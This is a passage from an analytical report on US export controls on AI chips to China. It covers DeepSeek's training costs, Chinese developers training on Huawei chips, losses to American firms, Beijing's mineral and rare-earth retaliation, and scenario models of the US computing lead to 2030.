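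News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3 percent in October. A percentage gap can shrink just because a test becomes too easy. If an American model scores 70 and a Chinese one 60, the gap is 14 percent. If their successors score 98 and 95, the gap is 3 percent, even if the Chinese developer still takes as many months to catch up with each American model.

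A lag of four to nine months is surprisingly short for Chinese developers with about a seventh of the computing power. They can learn from published American research, train on American models' answers and find ways to use less computation. They also need only match the best American models, without repeating all the failed experiments that led to them.

Test scores also don't measure much of what computing power is useful for. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to "virtual employees" and points out that a country with ten times the computing power can put far more of them to work, even if each is no better than its foreign rival. In January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving existing customers took up most of his team's computing power. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic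 within three to five years at less than 20 percent. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) described similarly cautious views among other Chinese experts.

### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek published V3 in late December 2024 and R1, which reasons at length before answering, on January 20, 2025. R1 came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model on several tests. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value in one day, partly because investors had read that DeepSeek trained V3 for less than $6 million.

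The figure came from DeepSeek's own technical report. The company counted 2.788 million hours of work by H800 chips and assumed that each hour would cost $2 to rent:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

With 2,048 chips running around the clock, the training took about 57 days. The arithmetic is sound, and the number of hours is plausible for a model of V3's size. But the cost figure covers only the final training run. DeepSeek wrote that it had left out earlier research and experiments, and it also left out salaries and the cost of acquiring data. DeepSeek did not rent the chips, and at $30,000 each, 2,048 of them would cost about $60 million to buy. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including weaker versions, and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers.

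Turning V3 into R1 added little to the cost of the final run. In *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers put the added cost at $294,000, using 512 H800s. They also acknowledged using A100s for preparatory work with smaller models.

Many people saw DeepSeek's success as proof that the controls had failed. A company of fewer than 200 people had almost caught up with the world's richest laboratories, using chips that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy US rules. Some argued that the controls had even helped DeepSeek, because engineers with fewer and slower chips had to find more efficient methods. DeepSeek trained in 8-bit arithmetic, activated only a small part of the model for each word fragment and carefully scheduled traffic between chips. It then published these methods for other Chinese developers to use.

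Defenders of the controls replied that the H800 existed because of the loophole in the 2022 rule, which BIS closed in October 2023. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers legally bought about 116,000 H800s in the year before the loophole closed, and V3's training used less than 2 percent of that number. Chinese companies had also bought about 198,000 A100s before the first controls, and High-Flyer owned 10,000 of them. A model from 2024 is therefore weak evidence of how well the stricter rule of late 2023 works.

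Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that DeepSeek's V3 model was not unusually cheap for its time. The cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling severalfold each year, he said, and V3 performed about as well as American models seven to ten months older. He thought DeepSeek's methods would also help American companies, which could apply them to far more chips.

The controls' defenders also cited a July 2024 interview in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese publication 36Kr that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He had no obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness to a Chinese audience. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek, encouraged by the authorities, had tried to train its next model on Huawei chips but went back to Nvidia's for training after persistent technical problems.

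V3 is therefore good evidence that the 2022 limits were badly designed and that a skilled team can do a lot with a few thousand good chips. It is a poor test of the stricter rules that followed, and models from 2026 are a better one because Chinese developers had by then worked under those rules for more than two years.

### Training on Chinese chips

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026 and said it had optimized the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. According to a transcript leaked in July, Liang reportedly told investors in a private meeting that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 recent Nvidia chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, judged this four-to-one ratio fair for running a finished model, but put the ratio for training at eight or ten to one.

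Cunningham also found no public proof that DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for the main part of V4's training. A fleet of that size could serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of the reinforcement learning. The first and longest stage is harder, because one failed chip can hold up thousands of others.

The delivery company Meituan made a bolder claim. It said it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The model has 1.6 trillion weights but uses an average of about 48 billion for each fragment, and it trained on about 35 trillion fragments:

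6 × (4.8 × 10¹⁰) × (3.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵

That is about three times the computation DeepSeek used for V3. Meituan did not name the chips, but it said they had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which rules out Huawei's newer models. Cunningham calculated that 50,000 chips like Huawei's older Ascend 910B could have done the computation in about 33 days. He considered the claim feasible, though nobody outside the company can verify it. In independent tests, LongCat performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and well below the leading models.

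He estimated that a cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, Huawei's best chip, would need about seven weeks to train a model as demanding as Kimi K3. The same number of Nvidia's GB300s could theoretically do it in five days. The final training run may use a fifth or less of a project's total computing, so he thought a developer would need 50,000 to 100,000 chips of this class for much of a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, so a single project could occupy between a sixth and a third of them.

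Cunningham concluded that the controls increasingly affect the design and cost of Chinese models more than whether developers can build them. Consistent with this, DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

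Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reported a Huawei executive's claim that Chinese chipmakers, led by Huawei, had largely overcome the American restrictions, though Chinese companies have an incentive to sound more confident. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, a more neutral source, supports part of the claim, reporting that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to train some.

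### What the controls cost American companies

Nvidia's sales in China grew under Biden's controls. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, its revenue there, counting Hong Kong, was $5.8 billion, or 21 percent of its total. Two years later it was $17.1 billion, but only 13 percent of a much larger total. Demand for AI chips had risen sharply, and Nvidia met part of that demand in China with the A800, H800 and H20.

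Nvidia would presumably have sold more without the controls. But its best chips were scarce for much of this period, so an H100 that China could not buy usually went to another customer. The H20 was different because Nvidia had made it for China. When the Trump administration banned it in April 2025, Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use.

Geopolitechs noted that in the following quarter Nvidia sold no H20s in China and its total H20 sales fell by $4 billion. Nvidia's revenue from data-center computing fell by 1 percent from the previous quarter but was still 50 percent higher than a year earlier. Losing China was expensive for Nvidia but did not stop its rapid growth, though the loss could matter more if demand elsewhere weakens or Huawei begins to compete abroad.

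Equipment makers did better than they had expected. After the October 2022 rule, Applied Materials forecast that it would lose about $2.5 billion in sales over the next fiscal year, and Lam Research forecast that it would lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion in 2023. But Chinese factories could still legally buy machines for making older chips, and they bought huge numbers of them, partly because they feared further restrictions. China's share of Lam's revenue rose from 26 percent in the year to June 2023 to 42 percent a year later. Its share of Applied Materials' revenue rose from 27 to 37 percent.

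Some of those purchases would otherwise have been made later, and Chinese toolmakers have been taking part of the market. The largest, Naura, doubled its revenue from 14.7 billion yuan in 2022 to 29.8 billion yuan (about $4.1 billion) in 2024. Its American competitors may lose these customers for good.

The best study of smaller suppliers, by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, looked at American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to US export controls. In the days around each announcement, the suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 percentage points more than the market's movements would predict, a combined loss of $130 billion in market value. The suppliers later borrowed less from banks, earned lower profits and employed fewer people. The economists found little sign that the suppliers replaced lost customers with buyers in the United States or friendly countries.

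These results cover listings of particular Chinese companies over several years, some made before Biden took office, so they do not measure the cost of the October 2022 rule. Share prices also reflect investors' expectations, which can be wrong, as the equipment makers' forecasts were. But the study shows that the harm extends beyond a few well-known chip companies.

### China's response

The Chinese foreign ministry condemned the October 2022 rule the day after it appeared, accusing Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its "sci-tech hegemony". Beijing retaliated cautiously at first. It has continued to say that the United States stretches the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies, breaking trade rules and disrupting supply chains that everyone depends on.

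| Date | Chinese measure | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Complaint to the World Trade Organization (WTO) | US controls of October 2022 |
| May 2023 | Operators of critical infrastructure barred from buying Micron's products | Dutch and Japanese agreement to restrict equipment |
| August 2023 | Licenses required to export gallium and germanium | Publication of the Dutch rules |
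| December 2024 | Ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and an antitrust investigation of Nvidia | US controls on memory and equipment |
| April 2025 | Licenses required to export seven rare earths and magnets containing them | New US tariffs |
| October 2025 | Controls on foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | US rule on companies owned by Entity List firms |

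China's WTO complaint had little chance of changing anything. The United States argued that the WTO could not rule on national security. Even if China had won, the United States could have appealed to the WTO's appeals body, which had been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of its judges.

Micron was a convenient target for China because Samsung and SK Hynix make similar memory chips, so China could hurt an American company without depriving its own industry. Micron warned that it might lose about half of its sales to customers based in China and Hong Kong, a loss of more than a tenth of its total revenue.

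The mineral controls gave China much more leverage. China refines about 98 percent of the world's new gallium, used in radars and power electronics, and about 60 percent of its germanium, used in infrared lenses and optical fiber. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a total ban on both would reduce American output by about $3.4 billion, which is small for the whole economy but serious for the companies that need the metals. Some shipments also got around the December 2024 ban, as they do the American chip controls. Reuters found in 2025 that unusually large amounts of antimony were reaching the United States through Thailand and Mexico.

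Rare earths gave China even more leverage. Within weeks of its April 2025 export controls, some carmakers in the United States and Europe had to pause production because they could not get magnets. Ruberry (2026) reported in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* that China has about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make chips and supplies more than 5 percent of American chipmakers' equipment and materials.

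China's October 2025 rules copied the design of the American ones. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese license to export goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. Beijing promised case-by-case review for uses in making logic chips at 14 nanometers or below, the same threshold BIS had set for Chinese factories three years earlier. In November 2025, Beijing suspended the rules for a year as part of the truce with Washington.

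Not all of this harm resulted from Biden's controls. China imposed the rare earth restrictions of April 2025 in response to Trump's tariffs, and it had first used rare earths as leverage in a dispute with Japan in 2010. But the chip controls gave Beijing a grievance and a model for its own restrictions.

Besides retaliating, the Chinese government supported domestic chip production. In May 2024 it launched the third phase of its main chip investment fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion). Cunningham notes that shares in the memory maker CXMT rose by nearly 500 percent on their first day of trading in 2026, and that ByteDance signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the company.

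Beijing also began to discourage purchases from Nvidia. On July 31, 2025, two weeks after Washington agreed to allow the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained a back door, which Nvidia denied. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials were also insulted by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers hooked. In September the regulator reportedly told large internet companies to stop buying another chip that Nvidia had made for China, and in November Reuters reported that state-funded data centers had to use Chinese chips. Beijing later held back most H200 imports.

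### Time gained and self-reliance

Supporters say the controls delayed China's progress in AI, while Nvidia and other critics say they mainly pushed China to build its own chip industry. Both claims can be true, because the controls could reduce the computing power China has now and still increase how much it can make later.

China wanted its own chip industry before the United States imposed the October 2022 controls. The Chinese government set up its chip investment fund in 2014 and announced ambitious targets for domestic production in 2015. American sanctions on the telecommunications companies ZTE and Huawei between 2018 and 2020 then made the danger of depending on American suppliers obvious. The October 2022 controls could still change the behavior of private Chinese companies, which had little interest in inferior domestic chips while they could buy Nvidia's.

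Huawei's competing chips were on sale in 2024, but Chinese companies still bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s, worth almost $18 billion according to Epoch AI, before the H20 was banned in April 2025. In the year after the ban, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of computing power in China, at least on paper. The ban did push Chinese companies to Huawei, as critics had warned.

But Washington soon lifted the ban, and Beijing then kept buyers away. Chinese policy would therefore have moved some of this demand to Huawei even if American policy had never changed. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, similarly argued that selling the H200 would add to China's computing power and do little to slow China's push for domestic chips.

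The chip controls increase demand for Chinese chips, but the equipment controls limit how many China can produce. Huawei already sells everything it can make, so more customers do not automatically lead to more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations argued that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If that is right, the controls have so far deprived China of much more computing power than they have led it to produce.

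China is more self-reliant in older chips and some kinds of equipment, as Naura's growth shows, but it is still far from fully self-reliant. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply disruptions as the United States.

The evidence that the controls slowed China is stronger for the amount of AI it can use than for the quality of its best models. Chinese developers pay more for computing, have weaker chips and struggle to serve their customers. But their best models remain only months behind, and on most measures the lag has not grown as the gap in computing power has widened. The lag might have been even shorter without the controls, though test scores cannot show whether it would have been.

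Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, modeled how the American advantage over China in computing power could change by 2030. If Washington lets Chinese companies rent chips from large American cloud providers, the advantage peaks at sevenfold in 2027 and falls to fivefold by 2030, or to threefold if China also succeeds in expanding its own chip production. If Washington instead restricts renting, stops smuggling and ends H200 sales, the advantage reaches twelvefold in 2027. By 2030 it is seventeenfold if Chinese production disappoints but only fivefold if production grows quickly.

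In these scenarios, strict controls leave the United States further ahead in 2030 whether or not China can produce good chips in large numbers, but they make much less difference if it can. The critics would be fully right only if the controls caused China to succeed. Evidence of that would be Chinese chipmakers solving problems such as EUV lithography or the mass production of high-bandwidth memory sooner than they had planned before 2022, but so far they have done neither.

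The value of a few years' advantage depends on how AI develops. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over whether AI systems will soon be able to build their own successors without human help. If they can, and the leader then gains a permanent lead, a large American advantage in 2027 could matter more than anything China makes in 2030. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that a ninefold lead in computing power would then let a country run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, much like having a larger research staff. If progress is gradual, China has time to build the factories it lacks, and the customers American companies lose in the meantime matter more.
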